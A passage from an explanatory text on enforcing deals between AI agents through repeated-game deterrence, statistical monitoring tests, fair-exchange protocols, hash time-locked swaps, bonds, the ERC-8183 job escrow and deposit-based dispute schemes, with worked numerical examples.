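Cheating would yield only 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 27.6 = 22.4. The value 0 is the sum of 0 today, because there is no job, and 0 afterwards. The designer can therefore verify an endless relationship by checking two equations and the incentives behind them.

Levin applies the method to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players see one signal, good or bad. Suppose the payoffs range from 0 to 3 and the signal is good with probability 0.95 if both cooperate, 0.45 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. The players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Levin's conditions make this an equilibrium for δ between 0.74 and 0.83. Below that range, the temptation to defect is too strong, and above it, a player would cooperate during the punishment to end it sooner, so the punishment would not hold. At δ = 0.8, players who start out cooperating average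 1.875 per round, compared with 2 if the signal were always accurate.

Levin also explains why noise usually rules out full efficiency. To receive the best possible payoffs on average, the parties must receive them after every signal, including a bad one. A bad signal then has no consequences, so somebody will cheat.

Patient parties can often come close to full efficiency by transferring value instead of destroying it. A seller whose report triggers an alarm can do the next jobs at a lower price, so that the buyer gains what the seller loses. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's folk theorem, as Levin presents it, relies on punishments that treat the parties differently in this way. It requires signals that statistically distinguish each party's possible actions, and also one party's deviation from another's. The second requirement fails when two agents write a report together and the buyer sees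 only whether it is good, because a bad report looks the same whichever agent neglected the work.

### Reviewing many jobs together

A buyer can also react to fewer false alarms by judging several jobs at once. Suppose an honest job triggers an alarm with probability f = 0.05 and a cheated job triggers one with probability q = 0.5. Over twenty jobs, an honest seller triggers one alarm on average and a seller that always cheats triggers ten. If the buyer reacts only to three or more alarms, an honest seller fails the review with probability 0.075, compared with 0.64 if the buyer reacts to any alarm.

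The next table compares four rules at δ = 0.99, assuming that the alarms are independent of each other. All four deter cheating.

| What the buyer does | Honest seller's expected total |
|---|---|
| Ends the relationship after one alarm | 67 |
| Skips 5 jobs after one alarm | 322 |
| Ends the relationship after 3 alarms in 20 jobs | 299 |
| Skips 53 jobs after 3 alarms in 20 jobs | 351 |

Without false alarms, the total would be 400. Shortening the punishment helps more than reviewing in batches, but the two together work best.

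Reviews require a much more patient seller, because the penalty arrives late. At δ = 0.9, a seller at the start of a twenty-job block values everything after the review at less than 5, so it cheats at once. The buyer also has to keep the running count of alarms secret, because a seller that knew it had at most one alarm after nineteen jobs could cheat on the twentieth without risk.

### When the parties see different evidence

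If the buyer checks reports on its own computer, only the buyer knows when an alarm goes off. Game theorists call this private monitoring, and it undermines grim trigger. Suppose the threat of a boycott keeps the seller honest. When the check flags a report, the buyer can conclude that the alarm is false and that the seller, unaware of it, will keep doing good work. Another job is worth 5 to the buyer, so it ignores the alarm. A seller that foresees this can cheat safely. A public alarm avoids the problem because both sides then expect the boycott, and a seller hired anyway would cheat.

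When both agents check each other's work privately, they may also disagree about who broke the agreement. If one stops delivering after a false alarm, the other sees an unprovoked breach, because its check found nothing wrong, and retaliates. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information.

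The obvious remedy is for the parties to tell each other what they saw. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report their private signals, and proved folk theorems for them. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies their result to firms that agree to share information about security breaches but have only their own impressions of whether the others comply.

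The reports have to be truthful, but nobody can check a claim about a private signal. If reporting a bad signal triggers a boycott, the buyer loses trade and will keep quiet, but if it earns a discount, the buyer gains by inventing one. The buyer has no reason to lie only if its future payoff is the same whatever it reports. This can be hard for two parties to arrange efficiently without outsiders, because whatever the seller loses must be wasted rather than given to the buyer.

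Belief-free strategies avoid the need for reports. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the other has privately seen. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) points out that each player then doesn't need to work out the other's likely beliefs, a calculation that otherwise grows with every round.

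In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents can deter defection without having to guess each other's current mode. Suppose the discount factor is δ = 0.9, an alarm follows defection with probability q = 0.9 and cooperation with probability f = 0.05, and the payoffs are the usual ones from 0 to 3. Each agent starts by cooperating and switches to defection with probability 0.16 after an alarm. While defecting, it switches back with the same probability after any round without an alarm. Its partner gains 1 by defecting in any round, but the higher risk of an alarm reduces the partner's expected future payoffs by the same amount. The partner is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round, whether the other agent is cooperating or defecting. Two agents that follow this rule average 1.94 per round, close to the 2 they would get if both always cooperated.

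The weakness is that indifferent agents have no positive reason to cooperate. The rule also needs good evidence. With these payoffs, q − f must exceed 0.5, so the rule fails at q = 0.5 whatever the value of δ. Ely and colleagues report that adding a review phase can extend such results to much weaker signals in the prisoner's dilemma, if the two players' signals are independent. They also find that in most other games, belief-free strategies cannot produce a full folk theorem even as the noise vanishes. Sugaya (2011) later proved a full folk theorem for private monitoring in general, without communication, provided each player can receive enough different signals. The proof shows what patient players could achieve, but its strategies are far more elaborate than any described here.

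### Spreading news of a breach through a network

With more than two agents, some may not see a breach. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers agents that can observe and message only their neighbours. The folk theorem then holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one agent leaves the others connected. Otherwise, a single agent could be the only link between two parts of the network and suppress or invent news without anyone to contradict it.

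In Benso's equilibrium, the agents cooperate until one deviates. The deviator's neighbours then broadcast its name and the round in which it deviated, and this message travels in both directions around each loop of the network. To expose false accusations, every agent attaches a new random number to its messages in each round. A neighbour that catches an agent lying passes on the number that accompanied the lie. Agents further away compare it with the number they received from the accuser, and reject the accusation if the two match. In a ring of six, an agent believes an accusation after hearing it five times from the same neighbour without such a warning, and everyone knows the deviator's name within 28 rounds.

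If an agent deviates, all the others hold it to the lowest payoff they can force on it for a limited time. Since punishing the deviator may lower their own payoffs, they receive a bonus afterwards.

The proof assumes that neighbours see each other's actions exactly, that sending messages does not reduce an agent's payoff, and that at most one agent deviates or lies in any round. Benso leaves coalitions as an open problem, so an owner that controls several agents in the network could defeat the protocol.

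### Testing before punishing

Capitaine and colleagues (March 2026) replace the fixed trigger with a statistical test. They consider agreements in which a party promises to act at random, with set probabilities. Suppose the seller promises to check each report against a second source with probability 0.8, and a log that both parties can read records whether it did. A single unchecked report does not prove a breach, because the agreement allows for some. The buyer can detect that the seller checks less often than it promised only by measuring the frequency of checks over many reports.

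The parties agree in advance on the probability of each action, observe the actions taken, and keep testing whether the record fits those probabilities. Once a test indicates that it doesn't, they permanently stop cooperating. A wrong result can lead them to punish an honest party or miss a dishonest one.

#### The anytime-valid test

The first version of the test remains valid however often the parties look at the results. The buyer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Before each report, the buyer uses past reports to estimate how likely the seller is to check, adding one imaginary report of each kind so that no estimate is ever zero. After seeing what the seller did, the buyer divides the estimated probability of that action by the agreed probability and multiplies the score by the result.

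Suppose the seller has never checked a report. For the first four reports, the estimated probabilities of an unchecked report are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the agreed probability is 0.2, so the score is 2.5, then 8.3, 31 and 125. With two parties and a 5% limit on the total chance of wrongful punishment, punishment starts when the score reaches 2/0.05 = 40, at the fourth report. A seller that checks every other report, beginning with the first, reaches 40 at the 24th.

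If the seller is honest, the factor for each new report averages 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The same limit applies to each honest party's score, however many reports arrive.

A cheating agent profits until it is detected. With the payoffs of the original research job, Capitaine and colleagues' condition requires δ to be at least 0.98 if detection takes 24 rounds, compared with 0.6 if detection is immediate. Small deviations take much longer to detect. For a probability that is off by 0.1, the first term alone of their upper bound on the expected detection time is about 3,000 rounds.

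Detection is guaranteed only for stationary deviations, in which a party cheats with the same probability in every round. A seller can delay detection by building up a good record before it cheats. If it checks exactly 800 of the first 1,000 reports and then stops checking, the score takes more than 60 further reports to reach 40, because the old record keeps the estimates close to the agreed values. After a long honest history, a party may therefore gain by departing from the strategy, so the strategy is an approximate Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

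#### The batch test

The second version divides the rounds into batches of fixed length. After each batch, the parties compare its frequencies with the agreed probabilities, and stop cooperating for good if the difference exceeds a set threshold. The test ignores earlier batches, so a party cannot use a good record to hide later cheating. Within a batch, a party can still shift its behaviour slightly or take the most profitable actions first, but the threshold and the batch length limit what it can gain. The result covers every kind of deviation.

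| | Anytime-valid test | Batch test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | All rounds so far | Current batch |
| Deviations covered | Constant ones | All |
| Equilibrium | Approximate Nash | Approximate subgame-perfect, except after rare histories |
| Wrongful punishment | Total chance below a chosen limit | Certain to happen eventually |

The last row holds because every batch carries some chance of a false alarm, however small, so an endless series of batches will eventually contain one. Capitaine and colleagues show that this usually happens too late to have much effect on average payoffs, but they acknowledge that parties who are averse to risk or care about fairness may prefer the anytime-valid test.

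The proof also uses very long batches. For two players with two actions each, payoffs from 0 to 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, its formula gives about 1.1 million rounds per batch. The proof shows only that this length is sufficient, so shorter batches might work in practice, but it does not establish the guarantee for a few dozen jobs.

Both tests rely on a shared record of what each party did. They do not cover cases in which the parties see different signals. Capitaine and colleagues leave those cases for future work.

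### Known end dates

All these calculations assume there may always be another round. If both agents know that the hundredth job is the last, the seller has nothing to lose by cheating on it, so the buyer will not pay for it in advance. The ninety-ninth job is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every job before it. The customers that withheld their final payment in the catering games of Sajja and colleagues acted on the first step of this argument.

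Cooperation may survive in practice if owners ignore small gains. Cheating only on the last of a hundred jobs earns 6, an average of 0.06 per job. But a designer cannot count on owners ignoring the gain when the last payment is large.

The parties can avoid a known last job by drawing a random number after each job to decide whether to continue. A 95% chance of continuing gives a δ of 0.95 and an average of 19 further jobs. They must then trust the source of the random numbers. The draw also doesn't help if one owner secretly plans to close its business next week, because its δ is almost zero while the other side still assumes 0.95.

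### Agents replaced or updated between rounds

Replacing an agent need not weaken deterrence if the owner receives the profits, because the owner still loses the later jobs. But the buyer's threat to stop hiring works only if the buyer remembers the breach. Suppose δ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and f = 0. With a reliable record of past breaches, cheating costs the seller 18 in expected future profit. If updates or restarts erase the buyer's record with probability 0.1 per round, so that it starts hiring again, the expected cost falls to 9.5. At 0.3 it is 4.9, less than the temptation of 6. The buyer should therefore keep the record outside the agent, where updates and restarts won't erase it.

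After a seller is updated, several hundred good reports from the old version are weak evidence about the new one, and an anytime-valid test that keeps counting across the change will be slow to detect a decline. If the seller announces its updates, the buyer can restart the test each time. Testing in batches is safer when updates are unannounced. A seller that can return under a new name after losing a customer escapes the penalty unless other agents share what they know about it.

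### Renegotiation after a breach

A boycott hurts both sides. After a breach, the seller can propose that they drop the boycott and resume trade, which would bring the buyer 5 and the seller 4 on every job. It is in the buyer's interest to agree, and a seller that expects agreement has no reason to fear the boycott. Subgame perfection does not rule this out, because it only requires that neither party can gain by departing from the strategy alone, and here both depart together.

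The punishment is more credible if the injured party prefers it to forgiveness. Suppose a seller that has cheated must deliver one report free before normal trade resumes. The buyer gains 15 from the free report instead of the usual 5, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The report costs the seller 6 to produce, and the seller will deliver it if later jobs are worth at least that much, which again requires δ of at least 0.6. At that δ, one free report is also enough to deter cheating if the buyer always detects it.

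The penalty must be larger when detection is weaker. At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, having to provide one free report costs a cheat 4.5 in expectation, which is too little to deter cheating, while two cost it 8.55, which is enough. Work continues during the punishment, so nothing is wasted. But the buyer gains 10 from every free report, so if it alone decides whether an alarm has gone off, it has good reason to declare one.

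## Escrow, bonds and simultaneous exchange

A buyer and a seller that deal only once have no future business to lose. If they are programs that can only send each other messages, they also cannot swap the report and the payment at the same instant, as people do across a shop counter, so one of them has to go first.

### The last message

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner's *Fair Exchange* sets three requirements for a fair exchange. If both parties follow the protocol, each gets the item it was promised. For an honest party, the exchange always ends in either success or abort. If something goes wrong, no honest party wins or loses anything valuable.

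Even and Yacobi are credited with proving, in 1980, that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a fair protocol exists for swapping a report for digital money. It must end after some number of messages, so one message first gives the buyer enough of the report to use. The seller does not trust the buyer, so it sends this message only if it already has the money. But then the seller can stop just before sending it and keep the money, so the protocol was not fair. If the seller sends the message before it has the money, the buyer can stop instead and keep the report without paying. Extra messages, such as acknowledgements, only postpone the decisive one.

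The argument assumes that each item is handed over whole or not at all, that nobody can take an item back once the other side has it, and that nobody outside the exchange helps. Pagnia and colleagues also assume a network that delivers every message eventually but with no limit on the delay, so a waiting party cannot tell a slow partner from one that has quit. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove that fair exchange is impossible even in a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, unless there is an identified process that everyone trusts in advance.

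Cleve proved a related limit for coin flipping in 1986. If two parties try to produce a fair random bit by exchanging messages over r rounds, one of them can always stop early and bias the result by an amount of order 1/r. Randomised exchange protocols can come close to fairness, but they need many messages. They also usually assume that both sides have similar computing power, since a party with a much faster machine could stop early and work out the rest by itself.

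### Paying in instalments

*Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) instead splits a deal into small deliveries and payments so that, at each step, both parties gain more by continuing the exchange than by leaving with what they have.

Suppose the research report has 20 sections. Each costs the seller 0.3 to produce and is worth 0.75 to the buyer, which pays 0.5 before receiving it. After the first payment, the seller can still earn 9.5 by doing work that costs 6, so it continues. After the eighteenth, it can still earn 1 for work that costs 0.9. But after the nineteenth it can earn only 0.5 for work that costs 0.6, and after the twentieth it would save 0.3 by disappearing.

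A buyer that foresees this will not pay for the last section, and the deal unravels from the end, as repeated dealing does when both sides know the final round. Instalments alone therefore cannot support an isolated deal if every delivery has a cost. But they reduce the further incentive the seller needs to finish. A seller that would lose more than 0.3 by vanishing, perhaps because it would give up a small chance of another order, now completes the job, whereas with a single advance payment the loss would have to be more than 6.

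Sandholm and Wang, in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, call such losses defection costs. They find that what agents can achieve depends on defection costs, transfer costs and escrow fees, and on whether the agents have or can create special kinds of items to exchange.

The seller could also write the whole report before the exchange starts. Holding back the last section would then save it nothing. But it would already have spent 6, and the buyer could use this to demand a lower price.

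Instalments also limit the damage from poor quality. A buyer that reads each section before paying for the next loses only 0.5 if the seller sends nonsense from the start. But more instalments mean more fees. At 0.05 per payment, 20 payments cost 1 out of a joint gain of 9, and 200 cost 10, which is more than the whole gain.

Dividing a deal into chunks works only if the parts are useful separately. If the final recommendation alone costs 3 to produce, a seller that has already received all its money saves 3 by withholding it, however finely the parties divide the rest. A fast algorithm can find a safe sequence of deliveries, if one exists, when the value of each part is independent of the others. When the parts are interdependent, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, so planning large deals exactly is impractical. Sandholm's eMediator, a server built to demonstrate methods for electronic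 commerce between anonymous parties, included a planner that divides deals into chunks.

### Hash time-locked swaps

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly by agreeing on the order of its entries. Some blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that can hold money and pay it out only as their code allows. All the computers run the same code on the same entries, so no single operator can divert the money.

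A smart contract can act only on its own ledger. Suppose agent A has 10 coins on one ledger, agent B has 10 tokens on another, and a coin and a token are each worth 1. They can swap using a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint is easy to compute, but working back from it to the data is practically impossible. The swap has five steps:

1. A picks a long random number s, keeps it secret and computes its hash h.
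2. A locks its coins in a contract on the first ledger. B can claim them by submitting s before hour 48, and after that A can take them back.
3. B sees this and locks its tokens on the second ledger under the same h. A can claim them by submitting s before hour 24, and after that B can take them back.
4. A submits s on the second ledger and receives the tokens. Everyone can now read s.
5. B copies s, submits it on the first ledger and receives the coins.

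| Who stops | Result |
|---|---|
| B, before locking its tokens | A recovers its coins after hour 48 |
| A, before submitting s | B recovers its tokens after hour 24, and A its coins after hour 48 |
| B, after A has submitted s | A has the tokens and can also take back its coins after hour 48 |

The deadlines must differ because B can act only after A has revealed s. If both were at hour 24, A could claim the tokens with s in the last minute and then recover its coins before the first ledger had recorded B's claim. If A's coins unlocked first, A could take them back and then claim the tokens as well. The 24-hour gap must be long enough for B to claim the coins despite ledger congestion and any time offline, since B can lose everything it locked if its owner shuts it down for those 24 hours.

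This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the two ledgers together serve as a trusted third party. They hold the assets, keep time and reveal s to B as soon as A uses it.

A makes the last real decision. After locking its tokens, B must wait until hour 24, while A can watch the market before choosing whether to submit s. Suppose the 10 tokens will by then be worth either 12 or 8, with equal probability, while the coins keep their value. A completes the swap if the tokens are worth 12, gaining 2, and otherwise lets the deadline pass and loses nothing. This right to choose, called an option in finance, is worth 1 to A on average, and A pays nothing for it. B bears the cost, because it sells its tokens when they have risen and keeps them when they have fallen.

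B has an earlier option to delay or refuse after A has locked its coins. Shorter deadlines make both options less valuable but also reduce B's safety margin. A could instead put up a deposit that goes to B if A does not submit s. In this example, with a deposit above 2, A does better by completing the swap even when the tokens fall to 8.

The seller can use the same kind of lock to sell the research report. The seller sends the encrypted report with the hash of the key, and the buyer locks 10, which the seller can claim by publishing the key. This ensures that a buyer who pays can decrypt the file, but the file may contain two pages of guesswork. Pagnia and colleagues point out that the problem of checking the goods remains when the parties exchange keys instead. A seller can address it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden file passes a stated test without revealing the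 file.

Such proofs work only for tests that a program can run, and they can take a lot of computation when the test uses a neural network. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that methods of the time could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a small early language model, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time.

### Third parties that act only after a failure

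Two parties that trust the same third party may still want to involve it as little as possible. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, in which the third party acts only if one side cheats or crashes. Either side can force a timely and fair end without the other's cooperation.

Pagnia and colleagues show how a seller can prepare a digital product for this kind of exchange. The seller encrypts the product with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only the third party can open it. It signs both, along with a description of the deal, and sends everything to the buyer. The buyer checks the signature and pays, and the seller sends the key. If the key does not arrive, the buyer takes the package to the third party and shows that it has paid, and the third party decrypts the key. Since the buyer can get the key anyway, the seller gains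 nothing by withholding it, and most exchanges do not involve the third party.

A dishonest seller may have encrypted rubbish in place of the key. The third party then cannot recover the report, but the signature proves who was at fault. For a stronger guarantee, the third party can check the report in advance and sign the encrypted version, but it then has to do more work on every deal.

In *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a party that waits before calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. For a while, the opponent can decide alone whether the contract will come into force. It could use the time to look for a better offer, much as A can watch the market in the hash time-locked swap.

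These protocols are also easy to get wrong. The one by Asokan and colleagues turned out to let a dishonest signer produce inconsistent versions of the contract. In another, a negligent or corrupt third party could cause an unfair result, and the injured side could not hold it accountable. No useful protocol can divide the third party's role among several arbiters that communicate only with the two parties. The arbiters have to communicate with each other, as the computers that maintain a blockchain do.

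### How large a bond has to be

For the research job, the buyer can lock its 10 in a smart contract that pays the seller if the report passes an agreed test and otherwise refunds the buyer. The seller can still send a worthless report, which may pass the test.

Suppose the test catches a worthless report with probability q and never fails a good one. Honest work earns the seller 4, while cheating earns 10(1 − q) on average. At q = 0.6 the two are equal, so escrow alone is enough. With a weaker test, the seller must also lock a bond B, which it forfeits if the report fails. Cheating then earns 10(1 − q) − qB, and honest work is at least as profitable if

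B ≥ (6 − 10q)/q.

| Detection probability q | Average gain from cheating without a bond | Smallest sufficient bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50 |

The required bond B grows quickly as the test gets worse because a seller that skips the work saves 6 and loses 10 + B only if it fails the test, so q(10 + B) must be at least 6.

A bond that deters cheating may not fully compensate the buyer. At q = 0.5, a buyer whose seller fails the test gets back its 10 and collects the bond of 2, but loses a deal that would have brought it 5. Pagnia and colleagues rank seven degrees of fairness and place compensation below recovering the promised item by comparable means.

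#### False alarms

With a false-alarm rate of f, the condition becomes (q − f)(10 + B) ≥ 6. At q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the required bond rises from 2 to 3.33 and an honest seller's average profit falls from 4 to 3.33. The seller would earn the same profit under the best possible boycott with that evidence, but a forfeited bond can go to the buyer. If the buyer also keeps the reports that fail, it gains 5.67 on average and the joint gain stays at 9.

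With a poor test, the price has to change as well. At q = 0.1 and f = 0.05, payment and bond must total 120, so an honest seller loses an average of 6 per job to false alarms, more than its margin of 4. A price of 13 with a bond of 107 gives the seller an average gain of 1 and the buyer 8. But the buyer must not be able to influence the test, because it would gain 120 from every false alarm. This incentive is one reason some schemes destroy forfeited deposits in a dispute.

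#### Tests that resist cheating

The value of q depends on what the seller knows about the test. Pagnia and colleagues describe a buyer whose test scans a text for certain keywords. A seller that has read the test can pass it by stringing the keywords together, so the test may catch careless sellers but never a determined one. Buyers can also cheat, for example by supplying a test that sends them a copy of the report and then marks it as failed. The parties can prevent this by choosing from a library of standard tests or by running the test in a sandbox, which blocks programs from sending data out.

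Checking parts of the work at random makes a test harder to prepare for. Suppose the report contains 20 figures, each costing 0.3 to research, and the test checks one of them, chosen at random after delivery. A seller that invents j figures saves 0.3j. If the check is reliable, the seller loses the payment of 10 with probability j/20, an expected loss of 0.5j. Honest work is therefore more profitable for every j, even without a bond, provided the seller cannot predict or influence which figure is checked.

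### Locked capital and poor agents

A seller that posts a bond cannot use the money while it is locked. If the seller could earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking 50 for 30 days costs 0.41, about a tenth of the profit on the job. Honest sellers and cheats both bear this cost, so it does not change the size of the bond needed, but it can drive honest sellers with small margins out of the market.

The limit on how many jobs a seller can take at once is often more serious. A seller with capital of 200 can have only four jobs open if each requires a bond of 50. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the bond to 20 and allows ten jobs. Faster tests also help because they release the money sooner. Buyers and sellers may therefore both gain from spending more on testing.

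A seller with no money can stake only its payment. The buyer can raise the payment instead of asking for a bond, but it must offer at least 6/q. If the test catches half of bad reports (q = 0.5), that is 12, which leaves the buyer 3. At q = 0.4 it is 15, the full value of the report, and at any lower q no price works for both sides. At q = 0.5, a poor seller could do its first job for 12, lock the extra 2 as a bond and do later jobs for 10. It could also ask someone else to post the bond, but this gives the seller no more reason to work honestly unless it also loses something when the guarantor pays.

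A fixed bond also fails if the gain from a breach is occasionally far larger than usual. Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring and penalties work poorly in such cases, and cite an incident in which someone exploited an imbalance in payoffs and caused a $20 million loss. The research job has a known temptation of 6, but an agent that handles its buyer's funds may be able to take all of them at once.

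### The job escrow of ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for job escrow for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. The proposal dates from 25 February 2026 and is still a draft. Each job has a client (the buyer), a provider (the seller) and an evaluator, each identified by a blockchain address. The evaluator can be an outside party, the client itself or another smart contract that runs a check.

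| State of the job | What can happen next | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client and provider set a price; the client funds or cancels the job | With the client |
| Funded | Provider submits work; evaluator can reject; anyone can trigger a refund after expiry | In escrow |
| Submitted | Evaluator completes or rejects; anyone can trigger a refund after expiry | In escrow |
| Completed | Nothing | With the provider, less any fees |
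| Rejected or Expired | Nothing | Back with the client |

In the research job, the buyer creates the job, names the evaluator and sets an expiry time. After the two agree on a price of 10, the buyer transfers the money to the contract and can no longer withdraw it alone. The seller then submits a 32-byte reference to its work, such as the hash of the report. This fixes which file the seller has delivered, but the contract neither contains the report nor sends it to the buyer. The parties must themselves arrange delivery and give the evaluator access.

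#### The evaluator's power

Once the seller has submitted its work, the evaluator alone can approve or reject it, and that decision is final. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide arbitrarily, and recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs. Participants in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* have proposed requiring evaluators to post stakes they can lose.

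An evaluator can also harm the seller by doing nothing. At expiry the whole payment returns to the buyer, even if the seller delivered good work on time. If the buyer is its own evaluator, it can take the report, wait and recover its 10. The seller is then no better off than with a buyer that promises to pay later and does not. This form of escrow proves only that the buyer has the money. A seller that does not trust the buyer gets protection only from an independent or automatic evaluator.

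The standard does not stop an evaluator from approving work after expiry if nobody has yet claimed the refund. Whichever the ledger records first, the approval or the refund, decides who gets the money. Sellers should therefore ask for an expiry time well after the evaluator is due to decide.

A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* asks why the client cannot release the payment itself, which would be faster when nobody disputes the work. This would not weaken the seller's protection, since a client that releases the money early gives up only its own claim. Another comment points out that the standard fits one-off jobs better than jobs with two linked phases, such as opening an investment and closing it later.

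#### Added contracts and their risks

The standard has no bond for the provider, but a client can attach a hook, a separate contract that runs before and after most steps. A hook could collect a bond and pay it to the client if the evaluator rejects the work. Hooks cannot interfere with refunds after expiry, so the hook would need its own rule for what happens to the bond after expiry.

Crapis and colleagues advise clients to use audited hooks, but providers have at least as much reason to be careful, because a hook can block approval until the job expires and the client is refunded. A provider should inspect the hook before starting work.

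One of the standard's own examples lets an agent take the client's capital without submitting any work. A client hires the agent to convert tokens, and a hook passes the client's capital to the agent as soon as the client funds the job. The agent must deposit the converted tokens before it can submit. If the evaluator rejects the work or the job expires, the client recovers the fee and the agent recovers any tokens it deposited, but the recovery steps do not return the client's capital. To deter the agent from taking the capital, the client would need a bond from it about as large as the sum it handles.

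#### The sample code

The sample code published with the standard requires users to trust an administrator, who can replace the program while it holds their money. The administrator can also raise fees to as much as 100% of the payment, even on jobs clients have already funded.

The sample code also omits a safeguard that the standard's text requires. When a client funds a job, it is supposed to state the price it expects, and the contract should refuse if the price has changed. In the sample code the client does not state a price, so a seller could raise the price from 10 to 100 just before the client's payment goes through. The contract would then take 100 if the client had authorised it to withdraw that much. Agents that trust a contract because it claims to follow the standard, without reading the deployed code, would miss both problems.

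AgentLux uses this design for services and has published its escrow contract, which follows the ERC-8183 pattern. The published contract doesn't show how many jobs agents complete through it or how often evaluators reject work, and judging whether the design works in practice would require reliable figures on these.

### What the parties must still trust

All these arrangements rely on the ledger to record transactions promptly and in a fair order. Sun and colleagues describe how the operators who order transactions can see other agents' moves first, simulate the results, and insert their own transactions before or after them for profit. In a hash time-locked swap, an operator who delays B's claim past hour 48 lets A take back its coins.

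The parties also rely on the contract's code. If nobody can change the code, it runs as written even when it contains a mistake. Giving an administrator the power to change it allows mistakes to be fixed, but the parties then have to trust the administrator. Agents can at least read the code and check who can change it before they lock any money.

The data fed to the contract are harder to check. Sun and colleagues observe that a fully credible commitment can still fail if its inputs do not reflect the true state of the world. A contract on a public ledger cannot read a report on the seller's computer, and if the seller put the report on the ledger, everyone could read it without paying. The test usually has to run elsewhere, and someone has to send the result to the contract. Without a cryptographic proof of the result, a false pass will make the contract pay 10 for a worthless report.

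## Settling disputes over quality that no program can check

The buyer and seller agents can put the 10 in escrow, but someone still has to judge whether the research report is good, and a single evaluator can take a bribe or favour one side. The agents can try to do without a trusted judge by making disagreement expensive for both of them, by paying panel members according to how their verdicts compare, or by having an AI model read the report. They can also turn to the law.

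### Deposits that burn unless both sides confirm

A contract can work without a judge by destroying the parties' money whenever they disagree. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes this approach in BitHalo, where the buyer and seller both lock deposits and get them back only if both confirm that the deal succeeded. Suppose that each agent in the research job locks a deposit of 5 and the buyer also locks its payment of 10. If the buyer confirms, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer refuses, the contract destroys all 20.

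| | Buyer confirms | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good report | buyer 5, seller 4 | buyer 0, seller −11 |
| Worthless report | buyer −10, seller 10 | buyer −15, seller −5 |

A seller that expects the buyer to refuse bad work will do good work, because it gains 4 from good work and loses 5 if its work is refused. But once the worthless report has arrived, refusing it costs the buyer another 5 and brings it nothing. In a single deal, the buyer therefore confirms the report even though it is worthless. The seller anticipates this and cheats, so a buyer that foresees the cheating does not trade.

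Larger deposits do not help. A buyer that refuses to confirm loses its deposit whatever the quality of the work, so a larger deposit only gives it more reason to confirm. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow in which each side locks twice the price. In the research job, a buyer with a worthless report would lose 10 by confirming and 20 by refusing.

If the buyer posts no deposit, it loses 10 whether it confirms or refuses, so refusing costs it nothing, even when the work is good. It could therefore demand an extra 3 from the seller for its confirmation, and the seller has good reason to pay because it would otherwise lose its payment and its deposit.

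Repeated dealings can make the threat credible. Suppose the same two agents may deal again, and the seller cheats forever once the buyer has confirmed a worthless report. Refusing costs the buyer 5 now but preserves future jobs worth 5 each to it, so it refuses if 5 ≤ 5δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 0.5. With a buyer's deposit of 1, a δ of 0.17 is enough. The seller need not care about the future, because a refusal takes its money immediately.

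#### Goods that a contract can check

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's own protocol replaces the buyer's confirmation with a test that the contract can run in a dispute. The seller publishes the price and a hash of the digital good, and locks a deposit. The buyer checks that the hash is the right one and locks the payment and its own deposit. The seller then signs the file, encrypts it for the buyer and sends it. If the buyer complains, it must submit the signed file, and the contract compares the file's hash with the published one.

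If the hashes differ, the buyer recovers its payment and deposit, and the seller loses its deposit. If they match, the seller receives the payment and the buyer loses its deposit. With deposits of 5, a buyer that receives the wrong file has a payoff of 0 if it complains and −10 if it accepts. A buyer that receives the right file has a payoff of 5 if it accepts and 0 if it complains. Unlike a refusal under BitHalo's rules, a complaint benefits the buyer only when it is justified. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honest behaviour is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium for any positive deposits.

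The one gap in the rules is that a seller can send a string the buyer cannot decrypt, which leaves the buyer with no signed file to submit. If the buyer complains, the contract burns both deposits and the payment, so complaining costs the buyer 15 while accepting costs it 10. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's payoff analysis assumes that an honest buyer complains anyway, and leaves out the case where it accepts to save its deposit.

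The protocol works for an existing dataset or software package whose hash the buyer knows from a reliable source. A research report that the seller has not yet written has no hash, and a hash could not be used to judge the report's quality anyway.

### Juries of staked evaluators

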